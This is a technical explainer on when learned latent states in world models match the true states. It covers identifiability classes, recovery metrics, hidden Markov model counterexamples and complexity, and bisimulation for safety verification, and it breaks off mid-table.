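# When learned latent states match the true ones: identifiability, causal representation learning and verification

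## What it means to identify a hidden state

Many machine-learning models explain observed data with unobserved variables. For example, a network trained on video of a robot compresses each frame into a short list of numbers and learns how the numbers change from frame to frame. The robot's true state consists of quantities such as joint angles, speeds and loads, but ordinary training doesn't require the network's numbers to correspond to them. Identifiability theory studies the conditions under which they must correspond, and how closely.

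The problem is older than machine learning. Statisticians met it in factor analysis, which explains many correlated measurements by a few hidden factors. They could rotate the factors freely without changing the fit. Interest has returned because engineers now go beyond prediction with learned latent variables: they plan with them, infer causes from them and try to prove safety properties about them. A proof about a learned variable applies to the real machine only to the extent that the variable matches the machine's true state.

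### A robot arm seen by a camera

A camera above a workbench films an arm with two joints and a lamp beside it. Three hidden quantities determine each frame: the shoulder angle z₁, the elbow angle z₂ and the lamp's brightness z₃. Together they form the *latent state* z. The *mixing function* g is the geometry and optics that turn a state into an image, x = g(z). It is called "mixing" because a single pixel can depend on all three quantities. The *encoder* h, which a network learns, maps the image back to a list of numbers, ẑ = h(x). The *transition model* gives the probabilities of the next state given the present state and the motor command. A *world model* combines learned versions of these parts, so that an engineer can enter a sequence of commands and predict what the camera would show.

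Many theorems assume that g is injective, meaning that two different states never give the same image. If the state includes the speed of the joints, a single frame violates this assumption, because it shows where the joints are but not how fast they turn. For g to be injective, either the state must leave out speed or x must be a short run of frames.

Chaining the two maps gives ẑ = h(g(z)) = τ(z), where τ takes the true state to the learned one. Outside a simulator, nobody can compute τ because nobody knows g. An identifiability theorem restricts what τ can be.

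### The definition

Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, treat a model as a family of probability distributions P_θ with parameters θ. The family is identifiable if two parameter settings that give the same distribution over observations must be equal:

P_θ₁ = P_θ₂ ⟹ θ₁ = θ₂

The probability θ that a coin lands heads is identifiable, because infinitely many flips would determine it. A computer could instead simulate a coin by drawing a hidden number z from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reporting heads whenever z is above zero. The chance of heads then depends only on the ratio μ/σ. Setting (μ, σ) to (1, 1) or (2, 2) gives 84% heads either way, so no number of flips can distinguish the two settings.

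The data alone tend not to identify the hidden state in a latent-variable model. For any invertible map φ, one can replace the state z by φ(z), replace the mixing function g by g∘φ⁻¹, and rewrite the transition model in the new coordinates. The rewritten model produces identical images, because (g∘φ⁻¹)(φ(z)) = g(z), so it fits the data exactly as well as the true one. Only assumptions about the model can exclude it.

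Some of these rewritings are harmless, which is why exact equality is rarely the right target. Kori and Russo (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, describe a robot that pushes a red and a blue block around a table. Two models may store the blocks in opposite slots. If the swap also applies to the effects of each action, the models make the same predictions and choose the same actions, and a definition that demanded equality would count them as different for no reason. Their definition therefore names an equivalence relation ~ in advance. A class of candidate models is identifiable up to ~ from a data regime D if, for any two models W₁ and W₂ in the class,

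P_D(W₁) = P_D(W₂) ⟹ W₁ ~ W₂

Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, express the same idea in terms of the encoder, which identifies the state up to a class 𝒢 of maps if τ belongs to 𝒢. A smaller 𝒢 makes a stronger result. The commonly used classes are listed below, roughly from strongest to weakest.

| Remaining ambiguity | Learned state in terms of the true one | Example with the arm |
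|---|---|---|
| Exact | ẑ = z | The first output is the shoulder angle in degrees |
| Permutation | ẑᵢ = z_π(i), π a reordering | The elbow angle comes first and the shoulder second |
| Permutation with componentwise change | ẑᵢ = φᵢ(z_π(i)), each φᵢ invertible | One output is the cube of the elbow angle |
| Orthogonal | ẑ = Qz, Q a rotation or reflection | The outputs are (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2 |
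| Linear | ẑ = Az, A an invertible matrix | The outputs are z₁ + 2z₂ and 3z₁ − z₂ |
| Blockwise | ẑ_B = φ_B(z_B) for each group B | Two outputs jointly encode the pose, a third encodes only the lamp |
| Any invertible map | ẑ = φ(z) | Every output depends on both angles and the lamp |
| Merged states | ẑ = f(z), f many-to-one | The outputs ignore the lamp |

Only some of these kinds of recovery can be ranked by strength. A rotation is a special case of a linear map, so orthogonal recovery is stronger than linear recovery. But a rotation can't be ranked against a componentwise change, because the rotation preserves distances but mixes the joints, while the componentwise change keeps the joints separate but distorts distances. Which is less harmful depends on the use. Merging states loses information, but this does no harm if the merged states behave alike in every respect that matters, a condition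 known as bisimulation.

The orthogonal row comes from the rotational symmetry of the standard normal distribution. Suppose the latent variables are independent and normal with unit variance, and the mixing is a rotation U. The density of x is then proportional to exp(−½‖Uᵀx‖²). Rotations preserve length, so this equals exp(−½‖x‖²), which does not depend on U. As Hyvärinen and colleagues note, data from such a model carry no information about U.

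### What the statement is about

An identifiability result applies to a class of worlds, a source of data and a learner together. For example, Sandilya, Liston and Grosenick (2026), in *Identifiable World Models from Pretrained Diffusion Representations*, freeze a diffusion model (an image generator that learns to remove noise) and train a small map on its internal representation. Their theorem gives conditions under which the map recovers the state of a moving system, up to a permutation of its coordinates and a separate transformation of each. The world must be one in which the frozen representation is a smooth injective function of the state, the next state depends on the past only through the present state and an observed input, and each coordinate has its own conditional distribution of a standard (exponential-family) form. In the data, the observed input must vary those distributions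 richly enough. The learner must use one of two contrastive procedures, which train the map to tell matched from mismatched samples. Sandilya and colleagues state that the guarantee does not cover a generic similarity objective applied to the same representation.

Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *From Generalist to Specialist Representation*, call identifiability an asymptotic guarantee that sets the limit of any model, even with infinite data and computation. More data therefore cannot make up for a lack of identifiability. A billion flips of the simulated coin determine μ/σ to about four decimal places but still leave μ itself undetermined. Identifiability also doesn't guarantee that training will succeed. If a network gets stuck in a poor solution, it has not fitted the distribution, so the theorem implies nothing about its latent variables.

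The choice of which variables count as "true" is also an assumption. Joshi and colleagues give the example of an electric circuit whose temperature, resistance, current and voltage can all be measured, although two physical laws leave only two of the four free to vary. A learner that recovers just temperature and current therefore loses no information, while recovering all four is equally correct at another level of description.

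### Prediction and intervention

Two models are *predictively equivalent* if they give every sequence of observations the same probability under the policy that collected the data. They are *interventionally equivalent* if they give the same probabilities under every action or intervention in a stated set, including those the policy never took. If the set includes leaving the policy unchanged, interventional equivalence implies predictive equivalence. The converse fails even with only two variables, as *Distinguishability of causal structures under latent confounding and selection* (2025) illustrates with the graphs v₁ → v₂ and v₁ ← v₂.

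Two models can fit the same data equally well but predict different effects of an intervention. Suppose v₁ and v₂ are normal with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.8. In one model, v₁ causes v₂, with v₂ = 0.8v₁ + noise. In the other, v₂ causes v₁ with the same coefficient. Both models assign the same probability to every observational data set. But if we intervene to set v₁ to 2, the mean of v₂ is 1.6 in the first model and 0 in the second.

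For models without hidden common causes, *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) proves that the observational distribution and the causal graph determine the effect of every intervention. When there are hidden common causes, a model can fit the data and still mispredict interventions. Suppose a human operator slows the arm whenever it carries a heavy part that the camera cannot see. The weight makes the arm sag, so slow commands coincide with sagging in the logs. A model can fit those logs perfectly by attributing the sag to the slow command, and a planner that uses the model will then predict that an empty arm sags when it moves slowly. *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (2026) describes the same failure in agents built from several language-model modules. Kori and Russo give the standard conditions for reading a prediction given an action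 as the effect of that action. Every action of interest must have some chance of occurring in each state. In addition, either the actions must be random or no unmeasured factor may influence both action and outcome once the state is known.

Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, trained image classifiers on 60,000 pictures of three handwritten digits in which the colour of the ink tracked the size of the digit. The classifiers made no errors on held-out pictures. When the researchers edited one digit at a time, however, the classifiers' answers disagreed with the shape-based labels in 26% of cases, the same rate as a rule that uses only colour. More pictures of the same kind would not help. The paper proves that, for any method that learns from observation alone, the worst-case expected share of wrong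 answers under intervention is at least half the largest disagreement between two models that fit the data. This lower bound is above zero whenever an admissible intervention separates two models that differ only on configurations the data source never produces. The result is relative to a list of admissible interventions and a limit on their cost, so models that agree under small edits may still disagree under large ones.

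### Each part of a world model separately

Kori and Russo argue that each part of a world model needs its own statement of what it is identifiable up to. Drawing on existing theorems, they take the latent state as a whole to be identifiable up to an invertible linear map plus a constant shift. A list of objects is identifiable up to reordering, and the same reordering must apply to both objects in a relation such as "the red block leans on the blue one". Passive data identify the causal graph only up to a Markov equivalence class, the set of graphs with the same links and the same points at which two unlinked causes meet in a common effect, so the direction of some arrows may remain unknown.

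The transition model, the actions and the utility function (the score a planner maximises) must be relabelled to match the state. If they are, and if the encoder and decoder invert each other on the relevant states, corresponding policies lead to corresponding trajectories with the same expected utility. If the two blocks swap slots in the state but the command "push red" still acts on the old slot, the planner pushes the wrong block, even though each part looks correct when checked separately. Kori and Russo advise aiming for the weakest equivalence that keeps the parts consistent with one another for the intended use. Their paper is conceptual and has no experiments. They leave the full formal treatment to future work and assume that the model includes every relevant common cause.

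A safety proof is one such use, for example a proof that the arm's elbow never bends past 150 degrees. A verifier, a program that tries to prove the requirement for every behaviour the model allows, needs a set of starting states, a region of the learned latent space that stands for "unsafe", and transition probabilities (or bounds on them) for every command the controller may send. Under a componentwise ambiguity, the elbow limit is still a threshold on one learned coordinate, but someone has to find the coordinate and the threshold, a step called grounding. Under an arbitrary invertible map, the limit becomes a surface of unknown shape. If the model merges states from both sides of the limit, no region of the latent space contains exactly the unsafe states.

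### Scoring recovery when the truth is known

In a simulator researchers know z and can compare it with ẑ. Three scores dominate. The *mean correlation coefficient* (MCC) pairs each true variable with one learned variable, chooses the pairing that gives the highest total, and averages the absolute correlations over the d variables:

MCC = (1/d) · max_π Σᵢ |corr(zᵢ, ẑ_π(i))|

*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) traces the use of the mean correlation coefficient (MCC) as a recovery score to a 2016 paper by Hyvärinen and Morioka. It adds that when the true variables are unknown, researchers compute the MCC between two training runs from different random starts. This measures whether the runs agree, but both could be wrong even if they agree. *Linear R²* is the share of the variance in the true variables that a linear regression on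 the learned variables can explain. The *structural Hamming distance* (SHD) between two causal graphs is the number of pairs of variables whose connection differs.

MCC measures how well each variable is recovered individually, while linear R² measures how well the variables are recovered up to multiplication by a matrix. To see the difference in two small cases, let z₁ and z₂ be independent standard normal variables.

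| Learned variables | MCC (Pearson correlation) | MCC (rank correlation) | Linear R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| z₁³ and z₂³ | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

The usual Pearson version of MCC gives the two encoders nearly the same score, even though the first mixes the variables and the second separates them perfectly.

On two simulated robots, Sandilya and colleagues report an R² of 1.000 and an MCC between 0.63 and 0.68. They compute R² with a nonlinear regression, so it shows that the learned variables retain the state up to some invertible map. This is much weaker than the componentwise recovery in their theorem. They read the lower MCC as a sign that the learned and physical variables do not correspond one to one. That is plausible, but they use Pearson correlation, which would also fall if each variable were recovered separately with a nonlinear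 distortion.

High scores can mislead too. Joshi and colleagues prove that the MCC of a linearly mixed code approaches 1 as the true variables become strongly correlated. An encoder that outputs 2z₁ + z₂ and z₁ + 2z₂ scores 0.89 when z₁ and z₂ are independent and 0.99 when their correlation is 0.9. Small samples also inflate the score. With half as many learned variables as samples, pure noise reached an MCC of 0.83. R² was robust to both problems in their tests, but Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?*, call it "a metric for predictability, not for identifiability". They trained a representation to contain one hidden cause and nothing else. It predicted that cause with an R² of 0.998, but it also predicted two other variables with R² values of 0.75 and 0.80, because all three were causally related.

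SHD counts every wrong connection equally. *Separation-based distance measures for causal graphs* (2024) points out that reversing one arrow barely changes the score but can considerably change the causal implications. A perfect score also does not show that the graph contains the right variables, since Yao and colleagues obtained an SHD of zero from representations that still mixed the true variables. In a simulation of falling bodies, Sandilya and colleagues recovered the graph without error although MCC was about 0.70. Their procedure first aligned the learned states with the known physical coordinates and then fixed the number of causes of each variable at its true value. Nobody has this information for a system whose state is really hidden.

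## Two hidden Markov models with identical outputs

A hidden Markov model is one of the simplest models in which a hidden state changes over time. It has finitely many states and outputs, so one can work out by hand what the data leave open. Zubia and Jansen (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Hidden Markov Model Identification*, define such a model by three tables of probabilities:

- the initial distribution π, where πᵢ is the probability of starting in state i;
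- the transition matrix A, where Aᵢⱼ is the probability that state j follows state i;
- the emission matrix B, where Bᵢᵧ is the probability that state i produces output y.

At each step, the model produces an output from its current state and then moves to the next state. The probability of an output sequence is the sum of its joint probabilities with each hidden path that could have produced it. Two models are *output equivalent* if they give every finite output sequence the same probability. This is predictive equivalence for a system without actions.

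### One coin, two explanations

Consider three states, a, b and c, and two outputs, 0 and 1.

| State | Probability of 0 | Probability of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 |
| b | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| c | 0 | 1 |

Model M starts in state a or c with probability 1/2 each. At every step it moves to a or c with probability 1/2 each, regardless of where it was. Model N starts in state b and stays there.

Take the output sequence 0110. In M, only the path a, c, c, a can produce it, and that path has probability (1/2)⁴ = 1/16. In N, the only path is b, b, b, b, which produces these four outputs with probability 1/16. The same argument gives every sequence of length ℓ probability 2^(−ℓ) under both models, so both produce outputs distributed like independent flips of a fair coin.

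Now suppose that c is unsafe. M is in c half the time and has a 1023/1024 chance of visiting it within the first ten steps. N never visits c, so a verifier that receives N can prove that the system never enters c, but that conclusion is false for M. Passive data can't distinguish the two models, because each output halves the likelihood of both.

Other models lie between M and N. Let the state at each step be a, b or c with probabilities p, 1 − 2p and p, independently of the past. The output is 1 with probability (1 − 2p)/2 + p = 1/2, whatever p is. Setting p = 1/2 gives M, and setting p = 0 gives a model that never leaves b. So even someone who knows the emission table exactly can conclude only that the system spends between 0 and 50% of its time in c.

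### Freezing the state

Suppose the engineer gains an action that freezes the hidden state while the outputs continue, and uses it for ten steps. In M the frozen state is a or c, so the ten outputs are equal with probability 1. In N the state is always b, so the freeze changes nothing and each output is still a fair coin flip. The ten outputs are then equal with probability 2 × (1/2)¹⁰ = 1/512. If any two outputs differ, M is ruled out. If all ten are equal, the odds in favour of M are multiplied by 512. M and N are predictively equivalent, but they are not interventionally equivalent for any set of actions that includes the freeze.

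Repeated freezes can also be used to estimate p in the models between M and N. Ten frozen outputs are all equal with probability 2p + (1 − 2p)/512. If the outputs are all equal in 20% of a large number of well-separated freezes, p is about 0.1 and the system spends about 10% of its time in the unsafe state.

This reasoning assumes that the action freezes only the state. If it also made the sensor repeat its last reading, N would give ten equal outputs too, and the engineer would wrongly favour M.

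### What went wrong algebraically

The emission row for b is the average of the rows for a and c:

(1/2, 1/2) = ½ (1, 0) + ½ (0, 1)

The rows are linearly dependent, so replacing a visit to b with a coin toss between a and c does not change the distribution of the output at that step. Some linear dependence is unavoidable with three states and two outputs, because there are three rows with only two entries each.

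But dependent rows do not by themselves prevent recovery, because earlier and later outputs can also carry information about the present state. For example, with the same emission table, a sticky chain could stay in its current state with probability 0.8 and move to each of the other two with probability 0.1. The next two outputs then have the following probabilities.

| Model and present state | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
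|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sticky chain, a | 0.705 | 0.145 | 0.040 | 0.110 |
| Sticky chain, b | 0.285 | 0.215 | 0.215 | 0.285 |
| Sticky chain, c | 0.110 | 0.040 | 0.145 | 0.705 |
| M, a or c | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

In the sticky chain, the next two outputs agree 57% of the time after b but 81.5% after a or c, so choosing between a and c by coin toss no longer gives the same output distribution as b. In M, the next state does not depend on the present one, so later outputs carry no information about the present state. The defect in N is instead that a and c never occur.

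### Conditions for recovery

*Finite state space non parametric Hidden Markov Models are in general identifiable* (Gassiat, Cleynen and Robin, 2013) shows when the distribution of three consecutive outputs is enough to determine the transition matrix A and the emission distributions B, up to a renaming of the states. It is enough if the number of states is known, A has full rank and the emission distributions are linearly independent. The proof also assumes that every state has positive probability.

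Three states can't meet the emission condition with only two output symbols. *Nonparametric identification and maximum likelihood estimation for hidden Markov models* (2014) requires only that the emission distributions differ from one another, provided that the transition matrix has full rank and is ergodic (the chain keeps returning to every state and settles into one long-run distribution). The sticky chain meets these conditions, but the transition matrix of M has rank one, and N is not ergodic because it never leaves b.

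The proofs rest on splitting the outputs around one moment. Once we fix the hidden state at that moment, the outputs before it, the output at it and the outputs after it are independent of one another. Their joint distribution is a three-way table, and each hidden state contributes one product of three factors to it. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, apply a theorem of Joseph Kruskal about when such a table has only one decomposition. The *Kruskal rank* of a matrix is the largest number I such that every set of I rows is linearly independent. Let I₁, I₂ and I₃ be the Kruskal ranks of the three matrices that hold the probabilities of each group of outputs given the state. If all r states have positive probability and

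I₁ + I₂ + I₃ ≥ 2r + 2,

the table determines all three matrices and the state probabilities, up to renaming. A two-way table never suffices for two or more states, for much the same reason that statisticians can rotate the factors in factor analysis.

*Parameter identifiability of discrete Bayesian networks with hidden variables* (2014) shows that in an important special case one can compute the answer with eigenvalues. Let H be the table of probabilities that a given block of past outputs and a given block of future outputs occur together. Let H₁ be the same table restricted to cases in which the output between the blocks is 1. Both are observable. Write L for the joint probabilities of present state and past block, R for the probabilities of each future block given the present state, and b for the list of each state's probability of emitting a 1. Then

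H = LᵀR and H₁ = Lᵀ diag(b) R.

If we keep as many past blocks and as many future blocks as there are states, chosen so that L and R are invertible, then H₁H⁻¹ = Lᵀ diag(b) (Lᵀ)⁻¹. The eigenvalues of this matrix are the entries of b, which are 0, 1/2 and 1 for the sticky chain. They come in no particular order, so the names of the states remain unknown. The eigenvectors give L up to scale, and linear equations give the rest. For M, every entry of H is 1/16 when the blocks are pairs of outputs, so H has rank one and no inverse, and the method does not work.

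Allman and colleagues prove that for almost all hidden Markov models with r states and κ output symbols, 2k + 1 consecutive outputs determine the parameters up to renaming if

C(k + κ − 1, κ − 1) ≥ r.

The binomial coefficient on the left counts the ways to divide k outputs among the κ symbols. With three states and two symbols, k = 2 and five outputs suffice. With ten states, the condition requires 19 outputs for two symbols but only five for four. In the proof, the blocks before and after the chosen moment each contribute a Kruskal rank of r, and the middle output contributes 2, which meets Kruskal's bound exactly.

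The coin example is a counterexample to the rank test in *Hidden Markov Model Identifiability via Tensors* (Tune, Nguyen and Roughan, 2013), which the paper describes as necessary and sufficient for identifiability. A model passes if the rows of a matrix are linearly independent, where row i lists the products BᵢᵧAᵢⱼ. If we drop the unused state b from M, the rows are (1/2, 1/2, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1/2, 1/2), so M passes. Yet a two-state model in which both states flip a fair coin has the same outputs, and no renaming of states turns one model into the other. The proof seems to fail because it decomposes a table that includes the next state, which is hidden.

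### Why "almost all parameters" is weak comfort

Allman and colleagues distinguish two standards. *Strict identifiability* requires every parameter setting in the class to be identifiable up to renaming. The class of three-state hidden Markov models is not strictly identifiable, as M and N show. *Generic identifiability* allows exceptions, provided they all satisfy the same polynomial equation, one that does not hold for every parameter setting. Such exceptions have zero volume in the parameter space, just as a curve on a sheet of paper has zero area.

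A stationary three-state model with two outputs has nine free parameters, six in A and three in B. The equation det A = 0 defines an eight-dimensional surface in this parameter space, and M lies on it. To prove a generic result, it is enough to find one model that satisfies the rank condition. The determinants used to test the condition are polynomials in the parameters, and a polynomial that is nonzero at one point is zero only on a set of zero volume.

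A parameter setting drawn at random from a smooth distribution avoids such a set with probability 1, so Allman and colleagues consider generic identifiability "generally sufficient for data analysis purposes". That is reasonable when nothing ties the parameters to special values, but engineers build systems with exact zeros and symmetries. If a controller resets its hidden state every cycle, the rows of A are equal. If two identical pumps take turns, two states have the same emission row. A fault latch never leaves its tripped state, and a fault that has not yet occurred has zero frequency in the logs. Any of these can put the true system in the exceptional set.

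Allman and colleagues raise the same problem for statisticians who fix the proportions of hidden classes in advance, for example by making them all equal. This restricts the parameters to a lower-dimensional subset, which could lie entirely inside the exceptional set. They prove that it does not for fixed class proportions, but other restrictions need their own proofs. *The Hidden Markov Ising Model with Exogenous Covariates* (2026) gives one for emissions that follow the Ising model, which describes binary variables that influence one another. It shows that these emission distributions are linearly independent outside a set of measure zero.

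Counting parameters cannot replace such a proof. Allman and colleagues recall the statistician Leo Goodman's example of a model with three hidden classes and four binary measurements. Its 14 parameters seem to fit within the 15-dimensional space of possible distributions, but the distributions the model can produce fill only 13 dimensions. As a result, almost every parameter setting gives the same output distribution as infinitely many others.

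Systems close to the exceptional set are a problem too, because they need enormous amounts of data. Abraham, Gassiat and Naulet (2021), in *Fundamental limits for learning hidden Markov model parameters*, study two hidden states that switch with probabilities p and q. Recovery becomes impossible as the outputs approach independence, which can happen in three ways:

- the chain hardly ever enters one of the states (the smaller of p and q, with lower bound δ, is close to 0);
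- the next state hardly depends on the present one (|1 − p − q|, with lower bound ε, is close to 0);
- the two states have nearly the same emission distribution (the distance between the distributions, with lower bound ζ, is close to 0).

In the worst case, estimating the emission distributions to within a small error E takes on the order of 1/(E²δ²ε⁴ζ⁴) outputs. Halving ε multiplies that number by 16. Safety specifications are often about rare states, such as faults, and if the system enters a fault state once in 10,000 steps instead of once in 100, the number of outputs needed grows by a factor of 10,000.

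*Uniqueness of Tensor Decompositions with Applications to Polynomial Identifiability* (2013) therefore replaces the full-rank requirement with a lower bound on the transition matrix's smallest singular value. This singular value measures how far the matrix is from losing rank, and it is 0.7 for the sticky chain and 0 for M.

### Deciding whether a given model is identifiable

Most of these conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a model that fails one may still be identifiable. Allman and colleagues describe a set of conditions from Ted Petrie (1969), one of which requires every emission probability to be nonzero. The sticky chain violates this condition because state a never emits a 1, but it is still identifiable by Kruskal's theorem. Zubia and Jansen therefore look for an algorithm that gives the correct answer for every finite model.

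Comparing two models that are both known is easy. If models with n and n′ states differ at all, they differ on some sequence of at most n + n′ − 1 outputs. For M and N this means checking 62 sequences of up to five outputs. The number of sequences grows exponentially with the number of states, but a method from automata theory avoids listing them. It places the two initial distributions side by side, with a minus sign on the second:

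(½, 0, ½, 0, −1, 0)

The entries sum to the difference between the two models' probabilities, which is zero at the start. After the models output a 0 or a 1 and move, the new vector of joint probabilities is half the old one. Every later vector is therefore a multiple of the first and sums to zero, so M and N are output equivalent. In general, the method tracks at most n + n′ independent vectors and runs in polynomial time.

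Deciding whether a model has any rival is harder, because the rival is unknown. Zubia and Jansen start with a fully specified model and a description of the candidate models. They ask whether every candidate with the same outputs equals the given model, is a renaming of it, or is bisimilar to it (its states behave alike in a sense that also covers their transitions). M and N differ under all three standards, since no state that occurs in M has the emission probabilities of b. The random choice happens when the state jumps in M and when the output appears in N. Zubia and Jansen use the same contrast between early and late random choices to build models that are output equivalent but not bisimilar.

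They consider two kinds of candidate family. In a *masked* family, each entry of the three tables is either fixed or free, except that each row must sum to 1. In a *simple* family, each entry is a constant, a parameter or one minus a parameter, and the same parameter may appear in several places.

| Unique up to | Upper bound | Hardness for simple families | Hardness for masked families |
|---|---|---|---|
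| Equality | ∀ℝ | ∀ℝ-hard | coNP-hard |
| Renaming | ∀∃ℝ | ∀ℝ-hard | coNP-hard |
| Bisimilarity | ∀ℝ | ∀ℝ-hard | coNP-hard |

A typical problem in coNP is checking that no assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula. A typical problem in ∀ℝ is checking that a system of polynomial equations has no real solution. The class ∀∃ℝ also allows statements of the form "for all real numbers there exist real numbers such that". A problem is hard for a class if it is at least as hard as every problem in the class. All the problems in the table lie in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with memory polynomial in the input size, though the running time may be exponential.

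The hardness proof for simple families encodes a system of equations in the output probabilities of models. For example, the system xy = 1/4 and x + y = 1 has the solution x = y = 1/2. Zubia and Jansen add a switch variable z and arrange the equations so that x = y = z = 0 is always a solution, while any solution with z = 1 must solve the original system. They use the all-zero solution as the given model. Another model in the family has the same output probabilities exactly when the original system has a solution, as it does in this example.

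A correct and complete algorithm exists, but no such algorithm runs in polynomial time on every input unless P = NP. The problem remains hard even if the models have only two output symbols. It also remains hard if an engineer who knows the machine fixes the impossible transitions at zero, since that only defines a masked family. These are worst-case results, so many models may still be easy, and the rank conditions above settle some of them quickly. Zubia and Jansen show that deciding generic identifiability is also in PSPACE, but they leave open how hard it is.

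The algorithm assumes that the output distribution is known exactly, so it would classify a model as identifiable even if no feasible amount of data could determine it. It could still be useful for safety, because proving non-identifiability amounts to finding a rival. An engineer who has learned N could add the condition that the rival must sometimes enter c, and M would be a solution.

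## Bisimulation, or when different states behave alike

Bisimulation is the condition under which states can be merged without harm. It is the loosest of the three standards that Zubia and Jansen apply to hidden Markov models, and the only one that allows a learned model to have fewer states than the real system. Whether two states count as alike depends on what an engineer chooses to compare, so merging states that is harmless for planning can make a safety proof impossible.

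### The definition

The usual setting is a *Markov decision process* (MDP), which has states s, actions a, transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) and a reward R(s, a). The next state depends on the past only through the present state and action.

Kim Larsen and Arne Skou introduced bisimulation for probabilistic systems in 1989. Sort the states into groups, and write P(G | s, a) for the total probability of moving from s into group G under action a. The grouping is a bisimulation if any two states s and t in the same group satisfy

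P(G | s, a) = P(G | t, a) for every action a and every group G.

In Larsen and Skou's systems some actions are unavailable in some states, which gives states a way to differ. If every action is available everywhere, a single group that contains all states meets the condition, because every action leads into that group with probability 1. Something else must then distinguish the states. Robert Givan, Thomas Dean and Matthew Greig (2003) used rewards. Their definition, which Zhang, Lyle and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs*, restate, adds the condition

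R(s, a) = R(t, a) for every action a.

Researchers in verification give states labels such as "hot" or "docked" instead of rewards, so they replace the reward condition with L(s) = L(t), where L(s) is the set of labels on s.

### A robot whose motor can overheat

A delivery robot works in a corridor of three cells, with a dock in cell 3. Its state consists of its cell, the colour of the walls (white or blue) and the temperature of its motor (cool or hot), which makes 12 states. The robot has two commands and earns a reward of 1 for each step at the dock and 0 elsewhere.

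| Command | Effect on position | Effect on the motor |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Advances one cell with probability 0.9; at the dock, stays there | A cool motor overheats with probability 0.2; a hot motor stays hot |
| Wait | None | A hot motor cools with probability 0.5; a cool motor stays cool |

The two effects are independent of each other, and the wall colour never changes.

*Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Dean and Givan, 1997) adapted a method from automata theory to find groups of bisimilar states. The method starts by grouping states with the same rewards or labels. It then picks one group, computes each state's probability of entering it under each action, and splits any group whose states have different probabilities. It repeats this step until no group can be split further. The result is the coarsest bisimulation that keeps states from different starting groups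 separate.

The method first groups states by reward, which separates the four states at the dock from the eight elsewhere. Under "forward", the robot enters the dock group with probability 0.9 from cell 2 and 0 from cell 1, so the group of eight splits by cell. From any of the four states in cell 1, whatever the wall colour and overheating flag, "forward" leads to cell 2 with probability 0.9 and back to cell 1 with probability 0.1, while "wait" leads back to cell 1. The states within cell 2 also agree with one another, as do those within cell 3, so the method stops with three groups of four. These groups distinguish position but not wall colour or the overheating flag.

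Adding the label "hot" gives four starting groups: cool at the dock, hot at the dock, cool elsewhere and hot elsewhere. From cell 2 with a cool motor, "forward" leads to the dock with a cool motor with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. From cell 1 that probability is 0, so the "cool elsewhere" group splits. The "hot elsewhere" group splits too, since "forward" takes a hot robot to the dock with probability 0.9 from cell 2 and 0 from cell 1. The method ends with six groups, each containing two states that differ only in wall colour.

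Other starting labels give other groups.

| What the groups must match | Number of groups | What disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 3 | Wall colour and motor flag |
| Safety label "hot" | 2 | Position and wall colour |
| Reward and safety label | 6 | Wall colour |
| Camera image of the cell and walls | 6 | Motor flag |
| Camera image and safety label | 12 | Nothing |

The claim that a model recovers the state "up to bisimulation" is therefore incomplete unless it names the labels. The three-group model predicts every reward correctly for every sequence of commands. One of its optimal policies is to send "forward" at every step, and a robot that starts cool and follows this policy is hot after ten steps with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. A verifier given this model can't express the requirement "never hot", because every group contains both hot and cool states. Requiring the model to match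 the camera image as well doesn't help if the image doesn't show the motor's temperature.

Bisimulation based on rewards preserves information about a hazard only in states where the hazard affects the reward. If a hot motor reduced the robot's chance of advancing from 0.9 to 0.5, the hot and cool states would be distinct in cells 1 and 2 but would still merge at the dock, where the robot has nowhere left to go.

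Unlike deciding identifiability, finding these groups in a known model is fast. *Splitter Orderings for Probabilistic Bisimulation* (Mohagheghi and Salehi, 2023) gives a running time on the order of |M| log |S| + |M| log |Act|, where |M| is the size of the model, |S| the number of states and |Act| the number of actions. After splitting a group, the algorithm needs to compare the other states only against the smaller pieces, so each state takes part in at most about log₂ |S| comparisons. Starting with states grouped by their shortest distance to the goal can also save rounds. For the robot and its rewards, this gives the three final groups at once.

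### Which safety properties survive the merger

Verification tools often express requirements in *probabilistic computation tree logic* (PCTL). Its formulas combine labels with "and", "not" and bounds on the probability of an event. The event may concern the next state, or one condition that holds until another becomes true, with or without a time limit. For example,

P≤0.5 [true U≤3 hot]

means that under every policy the motor is hot at some point within three steps with probability at most 0.5. The worst policy for a cool robot is to send "forward" three times, which overheats the motor with probability 1 − 0.8³ = 0.488. The formula is therefore true in all six cool states and false in all six hot ones. The two-group model is enough to check it.

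Bisimilar states satisfy the same PCTL formulas. The proof works up from short formulas to long ones. Bisimilar states have the same labels, so they agree on every label and combination of labels. If they agree on a formula φ, the states that satisfy φ form a union of whole groups of bisimilar states. Under each action, bisimilar states have equal probabilities of moving into such a union, so they agree on every bound on the probability that φ holds next. Repeating the argument covers "until" with a time limit, and letting the limit grow covers "until" without one.

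For such requirements, we don't need to distinguish bisimilar states. We also couldn't do so from a record of the labels, because any given sequence of commands produces each sequence of labels with the same probability from both states.

The converse is true for Markov chains, which have no actions to choose, but it fails for systems with choices. *Bisimulations Meet PCTL Equivalences for Probabilistic Automata* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2011) shows this with two states, s and r, that have the same labels. A policy can choose option A or B from either state, but it can also choose C from r.

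| Option | Probability of s₁ | Probability of s₂ | Probability of s₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
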